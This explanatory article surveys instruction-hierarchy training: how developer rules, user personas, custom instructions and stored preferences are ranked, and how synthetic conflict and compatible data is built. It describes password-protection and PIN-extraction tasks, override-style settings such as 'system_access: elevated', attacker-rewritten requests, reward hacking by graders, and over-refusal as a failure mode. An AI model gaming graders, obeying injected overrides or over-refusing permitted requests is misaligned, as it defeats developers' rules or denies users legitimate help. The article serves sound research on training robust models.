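# Synthetic conflict data for training personas and custom instructions below developer rules

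## Developer rules, user settings and the order between them

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text that a language model reads, to determine which instruction it should follow when two conflict. Companies need this ranking because several parties write instructions for the same model, often without seeing each other's text. For example, a firm that builds a cooking app on another company's model writes rules for the app, and its users add their own wishes about tone, diet or language. These rules and wishes are usually compatible, and synthetic conflict data is used to train the model for cases where they aren't. The data consists of invented conversations, mostly machine-written, in which the developer's rules and the user's wishes sometimes fit together and sometimes conflict. Each conversation comes with an answer for the model to learn from or a way of scoring the model's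 own answers. After enough of this training, the model should follow a user's wishes except where they conflict with the developer's rules.

Suppose the developer of a recipe assistant has written three rules: discuss only food, give no medical advice, and answer in English. On the settings page, a user asks the assistant to talk like a pirate and answer in French, and adds that she has diabetes and wants low-sugar recipes. The pirate voice is allowed, but answering in French would break the English rule. The diabetes entry is also allowed, though a model could easily misjudge it because it names a disease and the developer has ruled out medical advice.

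### Who writes what the model reads

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, describes a model's input as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI writes system messages. The developer, meaning a customer who builds on OpenAI's programming interface, writes developer messages, and end users write user messages. Tool messages hold the output of programs such as search engines, and assistant messages hold the model's own earlier replies. The application attaches the roles, and the model cannot check them. In an application built on the interface, it cannot determine whether there is any end user apart from the developer.

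The word "system" has changed meaning, which makes older papers confusing. When Wallace, Xiao and colleagues first trained a model to rank its instructions in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), they defined the system message as the application developer's text. OpenAI has since kept the system role for itself and added a developer role beneath it. So the "system prompt" in a 2024 paper usually contains developer rules, the instructions of whoever builds the application.

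Before the model reads a conversation, software converts it into one sequence of tokens, which are units such as words or pieces of words. Special tokens mark where each message starts and what type it is, but nothing in an ordinary language model forces it to give text marked as the developer's more weight than text marked as the user's. Wallace and colleagues compared this to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full privileges, no matter who wrote it. They argued that this was an underlying cause of a range of attacks in which users or outsiders overwrote a developer's instructions by typing new ones.

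A developer can state the order in the prompt ("my rules come before the user's"), and that may help, but the sentence is only more text for the model to weigh. The markers work as ranks only if the model has learned this from examples.

### What users set in advance

User settings are standing text that speaks for the user in one conversation after another. The live request, by contrast, is what the user asks in the current message. Settings come in four kinds:

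- A persona is a character or manner of speaking that the user wants the model to adopt, like the pirate.
- Custom instructions are directions that the user types once for the model to apply everywhere, such as the request for French.
- A profile holds facts about the user, for instance that she has diabetes.
- Remembered preferences are likings and habits that the product has saved, or that the model has inferred, from earlier conversations.

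These kinds of instructions can overlap. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people can use the feature to share anything they would like the model to consider, and ChatGPT applies it immediately to all chats. Users on the free and Go plans get 1,500 characters and those on the other paid plans get 5,000, enough for a persona, a short biography and a list of formatting rules in the same box. Developers also write personas, and those belong with the developer rules. A car-salesman bot is one of the standard examples in the 2024 paper.

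Remembered preferences are less reliable than the other kinds because the user may never have stated them. OpenAI addressed this in the current Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should distinguish what the user has said from what it has inferred, and should not turn a request made in one context into a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, if a user once asked the recipe assistant for a vegan menu because a friend was coming to dinner, the model should not assume that the user is vegan.

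### How products rank them

Under the Model Spec, every instruction has a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The table lists the levels from the 2025 edition, with invented examples for the recipe assistant.

| Level | Who writes it | In the recipe assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its policies only | No help with building weapons |
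| System | OpenAI, in the Spec, its policies or a system message | Extra limits for users under a certain age |
| Developer | The developer, plus some defaults in the Spec | Only food, no medical advice, English |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Spec | The settings and the live request |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults that context alone can displace | No swearing |
| No authority | Tools, quoted text, the model's own replies | A web page that a search returned |

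OpenAI's list places user messages at the user level and has no separate entry for stored settings. Placing the settings at the user level too is an inference, though a natural one, since they are instructions from an end user.

The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps this order. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 edition, presents a document reorganised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints.

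However, much of the Spec consists of defaults that users can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. That request generally takes priority over a lower-ranked default against abuse, whereas a request for help with a bomb is subject to a limit that neither users nor developers can lift. In the 2025 edition of the Spec, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. In the recipe assistant, the pirate voice would therefore rank below the developer's three rules and above OpenAI's preference for clean language. If the developer had banned swearing, the assistant would keep the pirate voice but not swear.

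Preferences the model infers rank below settings the user types. KIberblick reports that, under the new edition, a preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. In the 2025 edition, user history was one of the things that could override a guideline. If that still holds, an inferred preference can override only guidelines, which are OpenAI's weakest defaults.

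In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI promises that customization and personalization in its own consumer products will never override any principle above the guideline level. The same document allows users to override user-level defaults if they do so explicitly. These statements are hard to reconcile if "customization" includes the custom instructions that users write, but the wording also allows it to mean only adjustments that OpenAI makes, in which case they do not conflict.

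The help page on custom instructions gives no ranking, but it tells developers who want a similar effect through the API to use system messages. This affects rank because authority in this scheme depends on the message's role, not on who wrote the text. A developer who copies a user's profile into the developer message therefore gives it the same authority as the developer rules, perhaps without meaning to.

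Anthropic, which develops Claude, ranks an organisation's rules above user settings in at least one product. Its *Organization instructions in Claude for Government* describes instructions of up to 3,000 characters that administrators write for everyone in an organisation, and instructions that each user writes for their own conversations. If an administrator has asked for formal English and a user for a casual tone, Claude answers formally. The user's instructions still apply to anything the organisation's instructions don't address. Only administrators can view the organisation's instructions, so a user may contradict them without knowing they exist. OpenAI likewise notes that users may not be aware of developer messages. Many conflicts between settings and rules are presumably accidental.

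Anthropic cautions that the ranking relies on prompt-level instructions and that behaviour may vary in rare cases of direct contradiction, and it recommends that administrators test their instructions. The order here therefore depends at least partly on text in the prompt, and hierarchy training is meant to make models follow such text more reliably.

The page also leaves open what to do when the organisation and the user give different but compatible instructions on the same subject. For example, the organisation might ask for answers under 300 words (one of Anthropic's own sample instructions) and a user might ask for answers under 100. Common sense suggests keeping to the user's limit, which satisfies both, but a training set needs an explicit rule so that thousands of such cases are labelled the same way.

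### When a lower instruction counts

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this. The OpenAI paper presents a training dataset for the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. The rule treats each instruction as a constraint, meaning the set of all answers that would satisfy it.

Start with every possible answer. Take the highest level first and keep only the answers that satisfy its constraint. Then go down a level. If at least one of the remaining answers also satisfies the new constraint, keep those answers and discard the others. If none does, drop the new constraint and carry on with the set as it was. In symbols, B₀ is the set of all possible answers, Cᵢ is the set of answers that the i-th level accepts, counting from the top, and Bᵢ is the set that remains after level i:

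Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ ≠ ∅

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The sign ∩ stands for the answers two sets share, and ∅ for the empty set. Each step either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged, so a lower instruction can choose among the answers that higher ones permit but cannot restore any they exclude. The set never becomes empty, so the model always has a permitted answer, even if it is only a polite refusal. Some answers under 300 words are also under 100, so both constraints stay and the 90-word answer is permitted, as expected.

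For the recipe assistant, OpenAI's rules exclude dangerous answers, and the developer's rules limit the rest to English answers about food, without medical advice.

The next constraint is the pirate voice. Many of the remaining answers are in pirate English, which is still English, so the constraint stays and rules out the plainly worded answers.

The diabetes entry has two parts. The fact that the user has diabetes does not rule out any answers by itself, but it helps the model judge which permitted answers are good. The wish for low-sugar recipes does rule out answers. That constraint stays because the developer's rules still permit many low-sugar recipes, and a recipe is not medical advice merely because the user has a medical reason for wanting it. If the user had asked how much insulin to take with dessert, only an answer that gave a dose would have satisfied the request, and the developer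 has already excluded such answers.

The remaining constraint is to answer in French. The developer has asked for English, so no answer in the set is in French, and the model drops the constraint and keeps the set it had. If the user then asks what to cook with chickpeas tonight, a model following the rule gives a low-sugar chickpea recipe in pirate English.

The formula gives a bad result here if applied literally, because Guo and colleagues define each constraint set by role. The user's wishes then form a single block: a low-sugar chickpea recipe in the voice of a French-speaking pirate. No English answer satisfies that block, so the model would have to discard everything from the user, including the question about chickpeas. The researchers clearly do not intend this, since they explain the formula by saying that the model ignores the conflicting instructions. The sensible repair is to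 give each setting its own step, as in the walk-through above.

The repair also requires an order within the user's own level, since whichever wish is placed first wins any clash. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level, so the newest explicit instruction should go first. If the user types "no pirate talk today, I'm in a hurry", that request overrides the stored persona, although both come from her and have the same rank. Inferred preferences should go after all explicit instructions.

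A larger difficulty is that the rule depends on agreement about what each instruction excludes. Someone could read "no medical advice" broadly enough to cover any recipe chosen for a patient's sake, and the diabetes entry would then contradict it. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI counts an instruction as conflicting if it goes against either the letter or the implied intent of a higher one, so identifying conflicts takes judgment as well as set intersection. Wallace and colleagues were stricter still. They treated a request for a car-salesman bot to explain the Navier–Stokes equation, from the physics of fluids, as misaligned, even though nobody had forbidden physics. If the newer rule were applied literally, the bot could answer unless its developer had said "only cars". The recipe developer did say "only", but real developers will often be less careful, and whoever builds the training set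 will then have to decide what they meant.

Guo and colleagues also state the rule for roles in a conversation. Their order puts all user text at one level, with no separate place for text the user saved months ago. Extending the rule to personas, profiles and the rest seems reasonable, but it goes beyond what they state.

### How a model learns the order

A training example is compatible if one answer can satisfy both the developer rules and the user's instructions, and conflicting if satisfying the user would break a rule. The recipe assistant has examples of both kinds, and there are several ways to train on them.

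Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a conversation with a finished answer and adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Here the conversation would contain the three rules, the settings and the question about chickpeas, and the answer would be the low-sugar recipe in pirate English. The answer would contain no French, but nothing in the example would mark French as a mistake.

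A preference pair supplies that contrast by giving one prompt a preferred answer, such as the recipe in pirate English, and a rejected one, such as the same recipe in French. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model to score answers. Pairs can also train against the opposite error, over-refusal, which is the habit of declining or ignoring instructions that the rules allow. In that case, the rejected answer might be a refusal to suggest any recipe to a person with diabetes.

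In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. (Guo and colleagues count DPO as an offline form of reinforcement learning, so the terms overlap.) The grader may be a reward model or a short program. Models can find shortcuts to a high score, which researchers call reward hacking, so the grader's design matters a great deal. A grader that checked only whether the recipe assistant had answered in English would give full marks to a model that also dropped the pirate voice and the low-sugar diet.

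This training began with Wallace and colleagues in April 2024. They ranked developer instructions first, then user instructions, then third-party content such as web pages. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their examples either split one request across several levels or taught the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction.

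According to its help page, OpenAI also uses information from ChatGPT users' real custom instructions to improve its models, for example by teaching them to adapt to instructions "without overdoing it". Users can opt out. How much a model learns from an example depends on how hard the example is. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new illustrations in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A training set of only clashes like French against English would be open to the same complaint. The diabetes entry is more useful because a model that merely reacts to the name of a disease will get it wrong.

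## Writing the rules, personas and profiles

The recipe assistant, with its three rules and one user, would supply only a handful of training examples. A training set needs thousands, so researchers must find or invent many applications and users before they can label any pair as compatible or conflicting. Their choices limit what the model can learn. For example, a model trained only on settings like "language: French" gets no practice with personas such as a pirate.

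### A separate level for settings

Most published hierarchies put everything from the user on one level. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, split it in two, which makes theirs the training set closest to the recipe assistant's situation. Their five levels, from the top, are:

- Platform governance: the model provider's rules on safety and behaviour, which no other level can override.
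- Developer system prompt: the application's persona, scope and limits.
- Per-user configuration: a user's preferences and permissions for the session, such as language, formality and content filters.
- User message: what the user types during the conversation.
- Data and tool outputs: retrieved text, which has no authority to give instructions.

The order of the third and fourth levels is debatable. Bolliger and Jäger rank the stored configuration above the live request. In one of their conflict types, the configuration asks for JSON, the user's message asks for plain text, and the preferred answer is in JSON. Under this order, the recipe assistant would keep talking like a pirate after the user had asked it to stop. The Model Spec instead gives priority to the user's newer instruction. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) similarly describes a voice assistant with a fixed order: core rules,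 then the user's current explicit request, then stored preferences, then the assistant's profile. That system treats long-term memory as factual background, outside the order.

Bolliger and Jäger's order makes more sense for permissions than for preferences. One of their attributes is the access tier, which an application would normally assign, so a customer on a free plan shouldn't be able to upgrade by asking in the chat. A preferred tone is different because the same person wrote both the setting and the new request. Anyone reusing the data for personas and custom instructions could keep the pairs in which developer rules conflict with configuration, and drop or reverse the 500 in which configuration conflicts with the live message.

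### Filling the levels with text

The user messages come from two existing collections of instructions with answers, Alpaca Cleaned and Dolly 15K. Some rows also include a passage to work on, which Bolliger and Jäger use as the retrieved data.

The researchers took 20 rules for the platform level from the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased these and added new ones, which gave 200 candidates. The researchers then went through the candidates by hand and kept only concrete rules that a reader could check from the model's text alone. Each example contains three to six of these rules.

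Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the developer prompts, about 1,500 across 15 domains such as coding, creative writing and summarisation. To remove near-duplicates, a program converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The program discarded any prompt that scored above 0.85 against one it had already kept. This left 1,158 prompts, so nearly a quarter were near-duplicates, even though the researchers had set the model to write with considerable randomness.

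The user settings have much less variety. They combine seven attributes (language, formality, format, length, content filter, access tier and expertise) in six templates. For most examples another model, GPT-4o-mini, chooses values to suit an existing answer. Bolliger and Jäger consider this diverse enough to stop the trained model memorising particular strings. The model could still learn to recognise a settings block by its form, and a real user's paragraph about her life and tastes would look very different. The data is also limited to single exchanges and, by their description, to English, so it is unclear how much the language attribute can teach the model about answering in other languages.

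### Preventing false cues

Variety and matching matter because a model in training will use any feature that predicts the right answer, including ones unrelated to authority. If every conflict in the recipe data involved French, for example, the model could score perfectly by rejecting any instruction that involves French.

Bolliger and Jäger use a keyword classifier to assign each request to one of the 15 domains, then pair it with a developer prompt from the same domain, or with a generic assistant prompt if nothing matches. Random pairing would often put a request for a poem under a coding assistant's rules. Such an example is hard to label, and if mismatches were more common in the conflict examples than in the others, the model might learn to refuse whenever the subject changed, whether or not a rule forbade the request. The platform rules are deliberately not matched by topic, because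 in a real product they apply whatever the subject.

Alpaca's answers are short and formulaic, while Dolly's are longer and often draw on Wikipedia. If one kind of example appeared only in Alpaca's style, a model could identify it by length, so the researchers mixed the two sources before dividing them up. They also worried that if retrieved text appeared only when it contained an attack, the model would learn to associate all retrieved text with attacks. They therefore included harmless retrieved text in 70% of the preference examples whose conflict lies elsewhere.

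User settings need the same care. Every preference example includes a settings block, so its presence alone doesn't reveal a conflict, but some of the values are more revealing. Bolliger and Jäger create clashes with platform rules using settings such as "compliance_mode: relaxed" and "system_access: elevated". Few people would write these on a settings page, and a model could learn to reject the phrases without checking them against any rule. A clash between formal and casual English is less prone to this problem because neither setting looks suspicious by itself.

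### Rules from deployed applications

A generated prompt reflects the writing patterns of the model that produced it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, instead collected prompts that people had written for assistants already in use. Some came from the GPT Store, OpenAI's catalogue of custom assistants. Others had extracted these prompts and posted them in two public collections, from which the team kept 651 that didn't depend on uploaded files or custom outside services. The rest came from HuggingChat, where users share their assistants' prompts publicly.

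After merging the two, the team removed prompts that were very long, partly duplicated, obscene or not in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed each prompt's guardrails, the rules a judge could mark as passed or failed. The team discarded prompts with none and set 14 aside for testing, which left 1,850 for training.

The prompts they used contain 5.1 guardrails on average, and some are very odd. One assistant is Carlos the Duck, a resident of Baltimore's Inner Harbor who may communicate only by quacks and actions and must hide a secret backstory until the user says a particular phrase. A model asked for a typical creative-writing prompt would probably not invent Carlos. The number of guardrails also matters. When Mu and colleagues raised it from 1 to 20 in a game prompt, the pass rates of all the models they tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, fell towards zero.

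However, the filter removes much of what makes up a persona. "Only respond in English" counts as a guardrail, but an instruction to be humorous doesn't, and simple role-playing prompts were excluded entirely. IH-Challenge, by Guo and colleagues, is similarly restricted to rules that a short program can check. These restrictions make grading reliable, but they favour clear-cut rules. They will tend to miss real conflicts such as a user wanting sarcasm from an assistant whose developer asked for warmth.

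For each of the 1,850 prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that fitted the guardrails and five that conflicted with them, 18,497 in total. GPT-4o, with tools such as web search, wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The preference pairs cover 1,000 of the prompts and use GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones. A weaker model, Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote three alternatives to each, and Claude picked the worst as the rejected answer. This gave 9,968 pairs.

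Mu and colleagues then mixed this material with other datasets. It made up about 12% of the roughly 151,000 fine-tuning examples and a third of the roughly 30,000 preference pairs. The baseline was a model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary data with generic system prompts. The table gives the percentage of tests passed by Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Test | Generic data | Richer mixture | Richer mixture, then DPO |
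|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases on the 14 reserved prompts | 38.9 | 46.0 | 64.9 |
| Distracting examples of unrelated tasks | 21.2 | 24.6 | 66.7 |
| Rules for games and security tasks | 62.9 | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| Attacks and normal use from a prompt-injection game | 65.7 | 73.1 | 77.1 |
| Precise constraints in the system prompt | 52.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 |

With the same recipe, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher than GPT-4o mini on all five tests, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini with its own instruction-hierarchy methods. On the handwritten cases, the lead was well within the margin of error (66.9% against 64.4%), and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 83.3%.

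These gains don't establish that real prompts are better than generated ones, because the richer mixture differs from the baseline in nearly all of its contents and much of it is synthetic. Settling the question would require training two models on the same number of examples, one set with prompts from the GPT Store and the other with generated prompts, and testing both on applications from a third source. The 14 test prompts came from the same two platforms as the training prompts, which probably favours the trained models. The conflicts are also between developer rules and live messages, so any conclusion about stored settings is an inference.

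### User wishes in the developer's slot

One dataset in that mixture, the Multifaceted Collection, was originally built for personalisation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They wanted a single model to adapt to many people's values without retraining, so they had users state those values in the system message.

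Janus is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 197,000 synthetic system messages, each with its own answer. The data came from about 66,000 requests in existing datasets and a handwritten list of 107 values under four headings: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo invented three sets of preferences suited to the task, turned each set into a system message, and wrote an answer to match. For example, a request for a Python function might come with a message describing a mentor who offers several solutions to an audience that knows basic programming. Janus won or tied 75.2% of human comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct on preferences it had not been trained on.

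The collection contains no deliberate conflicts between the system message and the user, and the method makes accidental ones unlikely. Lee and colleagues removed requests that already stated preferences in the manner of a system message, and GPT-4 Turbo then fitted the new preferences to the task. In their preference pairs, the rejected answer follows a different system message written for the same request. A model can learn from these pairs to read the system message closely, but not whose instructions to follow when they conflict, because each prompt contains only one set of preferences.

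Jeong and Cho (2025), in *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models*, also aim for system messages that fit the data. Their pipeline, SysGen, generates messages for existing fine-tuning data that lacks them. It has no step that makes the new message conflict with the user's request.

Putting a user's wishes where the developer's rules normally go may teach the model to treat any stated preference in that position as binding. This does no harm in a product where only the user gives instructions. But if the recipe developer pasted the user's settings, including the request for French, into the developer message, a model trained only on data like Lee and colleagues' would have seen no example of such a wish losing to a rule. If the developer put the settings in a user message instead, the model would have had no practice with settings in that position.

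The two kinds of text merge easily when a collection is reused. Mu and colleagues took 20,000 of the collection's examples for fine-tuning and 10,000 of its pairs for DPO, so text that Lee and colleagues had written to represent users' values trained the model to obey instructions in the developer's slot. That probably helped the model follow system prompts in general. Its effect on user settings is unknown because neither team tested a stored preference against a separate developer rule.

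Janus itself may have learned little about the slot, because Lee and colleagues used a chat format that puts the system message and then the request in one user turn, separated by a line break. Nothing in the input marked the preferences and the task as coming from different people.

### Free-form personas, profiles and memories

No published training set appears to put free-form user personas, biographies or remembered facts in conflict with developer rules. Bolliger and Jäger come closest, with their short attribute lists. Research on instruction hierarchies and research on memory each supply part of what is missing, but the two have mostly developed separately.

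In instruction hierarchy research, the persona is usually part of the developer's instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) builds each system prompt from a base persona and a constraint, then adds a user request that breaks the constraint. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) provides 9,544 generated preference pairs for training, but it tests only the priority of system over user, system over tool and user over tool.

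Memory research uses much more detailed user profiles, but the conflicts are different. *EvoMemState* (2026) describes about 60,000 training examples, some of which contain memories of a user's beliefs, identity or supposed expertise that contradict objective evidence. The model has to learn when a memory should affect the answer, and irrelevant memories make this harder. *Memadapter* (2026) uses a 1,550-case benchmark with a similar purpose, including cases where a memory is out of date or doesn't apply to the question. A model might learn from such material that a user's belief in a false claim doesn't make it true, but it might not learn that a developer may forbid something true and reasonable, such as an answer in French.

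The term "persona conflict" can mislead anyone searching for suitable data. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), it means that a simulated user has contradicted their own profile, for instance by claiming to be a chef when the profile lists their job as civil engineer. *Mind2Dialogue* checks for these contradictions to keep its simulated users consistent, and the check involves no developer rule.

The prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) have almost the right layout, with separate sections for developer instructions, the user's custom instructions and retrieved memories. But the developer section does little more than describe the model as a helpful personal assistant, and the custom instructions in the conservative version tell it to use a memory only when relevant, so neither contains a rule that a memory could conflict with.

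Seven attributes leave out much of what real users write. *MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, generates profiles with stable facts, changing circumstances, personality traits, life goals, details of the people around the user, and preferences that hold only under certain conditions. The recipe assistant's user might want low-sugar meals except on her birthday, or mention a vegan friend whose diet she doesn't share, and a format like "length: short" can't express either.

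A conflict can also be spread over several memories. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) builds 40 personas with conflicting memories, varying their age, occupation, income, family, health and location. No single memory may state the conclusion, so a model has to combine several to notice the conflict. The same technique would suit developer rules. One memory might record that the user likes to cook from her grandmother's notes, and another that the notes are in French. The two would suggest an answer that breaks the developer's rule to answer in English only when combined.

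A persona can imply instructions that nobody has written down. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a user who asked for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, and forbade commas in the response. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern and obeyed the rule. With an analyst persona, it gave a fuller professional answer and broke the rule. In another case, the model refused a request without a persona but produced a detailed clinical document when given the persona of a medical researcher. These are two selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens, and the rule in the first came from the user, not a developer. Still, they suggest that if a user gives the recipe assistant the persona of a kindly family doctor, the model may start giving medical advice the user hasn't asked for.

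Most of the missing text could be assembled by combining developer prompts like those Mu and colleagues collected with profiles as full as those in *MemConflict*. Labelling the results would take more work, because many details in a full profile, such as the user having diabetes, aren't instructions that a rule could contradict.

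## Examples in which the user's settings fit the rules

Most user settings don't conflict with the developer's rules, so a training set needs many examples in which the right answer follows the settings. Without them, a model could answer every conflict example correctly by never following the user. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that such a model would resist prompt injection but be much worse at following instructions.

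In the first, supervised stage of Bolliger and Jäger's five-level training, about 9,000 of the 10,000 examples contain no conflict. The researchers made 5,000 of these by fitting settings to existing answers, 2,000 by splitting requests into parts, and 2,000 by leaving some levels empty.

### Splitting a request across levels

Wallace and colleagues call their method context synthesis. They had a language model write requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each request into pieces ("write a poem," "use Spanish," "use 20 lines"). They then placed the pieces at different levels and trained their model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. The pieces are compatible because one answer can satisfy the whole request.

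Bolliger and Jäger had GPT-4o split requests from their existing instruction datasets in the same way. Their worked case is "Write a formal 200-word summary of the following article in French", which becomes:

- Developer prompt: a persona with a formal register.
- User settings: a preference for French.
- Live request: summarise the article.
- Retrieved data: the article itself.

The model learns to produce the dataset's existing answer to the whole request. Given only the live request and an English article, it would probably write in English, so it has to use the settings to predict the French answer. It also needs the developer prompt to get the register right. Bolliger and Jäger argue that these examples show the model that a lower level may add detail, and they consider this essential for preventing over-refusal.

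The worked case doesn't assign the 200-word limit to any level. If GPT-4o dropped the limit, the answer would still be about 200 words long, but nothing in the prompt would explain its length. The model might then learn to write 200-word summaries without learning to follow a length setting. A second model could guard against this by rejoining the pieces and comparing the result with the original request. The case is probably only an illustration, though, because the researchers describe their training data as English-only.

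Split requests cannot teach the model which level ranks higher, so it has to learn the ranking from conflicting instructions. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, compatible constraints permit the same answers in whatever order the model applies them. If GPT-4o had put the French requirement in the developer prompt and the formality requirement in the user settings, the right answer would have been the same.

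Another limitation is that every piece of a split request affects the answer, while a saved setting may not. If the recipe assistant's user asks how long to boil an egg, her wish for low-sugar food makes no difference. A model trained only on split requests might try to fit every setting into every answer.

One example from Wallace and colleagues is closer to a real custom instruction. The developer's prompt describes BudgetBuddy, a personal finance chatbot that should be friendly and never give professional financial advice. The user asks for regular reminders to check their bank statements, and in the training answer the chatbot agrees and repeats the advice. The request is meant to apply from then on, although it arrives in an ordinary user message. But the example ends after one answer, so it doesn't train the model to give the reminder later.

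For narrow tasks such as summarising a supplied text, Wallace and colleagues made no compatible examples. They argue that if the developer has asked for a summary, the model should summarise whatever the user inserts, even if it contains instructions. This works when the user's message holds only the text to be summarised, but not when a product has saved settings, where a preference for French summaries is a real instruction that the model should follow. Bolliger and Jäger avoid the problem by keeping the settings and the article at separate levels.

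### Settings derived from an answer

For the 5,000 examples with fitted settings, Bolliger and Jäger had GPT-4o-mini read each existing answer from Alpaca or Dolly and write settings consistent with its tone, format, length and level of expertise. A short, formal answer might get the settings "length: short" and "formality: formal".

Randomly chosen settings might ask for a table when the existing answer was a paragraph, and training on that example would teach the model to ignore a legitimate setting. The researchers also guarded against this in their preference data. When another model had to write the preferred answer, they generated that answer first and then chose settings to fit it, except for any setting that was meant to conflict.

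A weakness of the method is that the answer was written without reference to the settings. If the model would have given much the same answer without them, training on that answer probably does little to teach it to use the settings, though Bolliger and Jäger didn't test this.

Bayes' rule shows how much the model can gain from reading them. Let x be the rest of the prompt, y the answer and s the settings. If the settings depend only on the answer, then:

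P(y | x, s) = P(y | x) × P(s | y) / P(s | x)

P(y | x) is the probability of the answer without the settings. Reading the settings multiplies it by P(s | y) / P(s | x), which is how often these settings accompany this answer, divided by how often they accompany any answer to the same request. Suppose half the answers to some kind of request are short, and GPT-4o-mini gives "length: short" to exactly those. The ratio for a short answer is then 1 / 0.5 = 2, so a model that reads the setting can double the probability it gives to that answer. If nearly all the answers are in English, the ratio for "language: English" is close to 1, and reading that setting barely changes the probability.

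The model can therefore learn from derived settings about features that vary in the source data, such as length and format, but not much about language or voice. Few answers in ordinary instruction datasets sound like a pirate, so the method would rarely produce a pirate persona. Facts about the user are even harder to derive, because you can't tell from a low-sugar recipe whether the person who asked for it has diabetes.

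For personas and profiles, it is better to write several answers to the same request, each for different settings, as Lee and colleagues did with their system messages. The request alone then doesn't determine the answer, so the model has to read the settings. This takes more compute, since a capable model has to write every answer in full, whereas deriving settings requires only a few words per example.

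The developer prompts in these 5,000 examples have a related problem. They match the request's topic, but Bolliger and Jäger kept the dataset's original answer, which may not follow the prompt's persona or limits. If the prompt asked for a cheerful tone and the answer was dry, a supposedly compatible example would train the model to overlook a developer rule. This matters less in the second stage of training, where Claude Sonnet 4 used the developer's persona to write the preferred answers in 2,500 of the preference pairs.

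### Prompts with missing levels

Many real prompts don't have text at all five levels. A new user of the recipe assistant has an empty settings page, and a simple chatbot may retrieve no documents. Bolliger and Jäger included 500 examples of each of four incomplete layouts:

| Situation | Levels present |
|---|---|
| Simple chatbot | Developer prompt, live request |
| Standard deployment | Platform rules, developer prompt, live request |
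| Search or tool use | Developer prompt, live request, retrieved data |
| User with saved settings | Platform rules, developer prompt, user settings, live request |

An empty level in the hierarchy rules out no answers, so the model should go on to the next level. A model trained only on examples with all five levels filled might do something less sensible, such as treat a sentence in the developer prompt as the user's preference.

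Three of the four layouts have no user settings, which gives the model 1,500 examples of users who have saved nothing. These examples appear only in the first stage of training, because every preference example has a settings block. None of the four layouts has settings without a developer prompt. Training data for a general chat product with custom instructions but no application rules would need to include that layout.

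### Harmless requests that look forbidden

The compatible examples described so far look harmless. Lookalike examples resemble conflicts, and the model makes an error if it refuses them.

Several tasks in Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge give the model a password or PIN to protect. A model could do well on these by refusing whenever anyone mentions a password, so the researchers added tasks to discourage over-refusal. In one, the instructions read "Your password is: harmony. It is not confidential." If the user asks for the password, the model should give it. The request is the same as in an ordinary password task, so the model has to read the rule to know what to do.

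The permission must come from the higher level. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lower-level text should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. If a user's saved profile contained "The password is not confidential", the model should still protect a password that the developer had called secret. A training set could place that sentence in the developer's message in some examples and in the user's profile in others, so that the correct response would depend on where it appeared.

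Guo and colleagues also made lookalikes by keeping the rule and changing the request. In their example, the system message gives the model the secret PIN 4667 and forbids the model to reveal it. The original request is for a dummy four-digit PIN to use in testing, which is allowed as long as the model doesn't answer 4667. An attacker model rewrites this request so that it sounds forbidden but is still for a dummy PIN.

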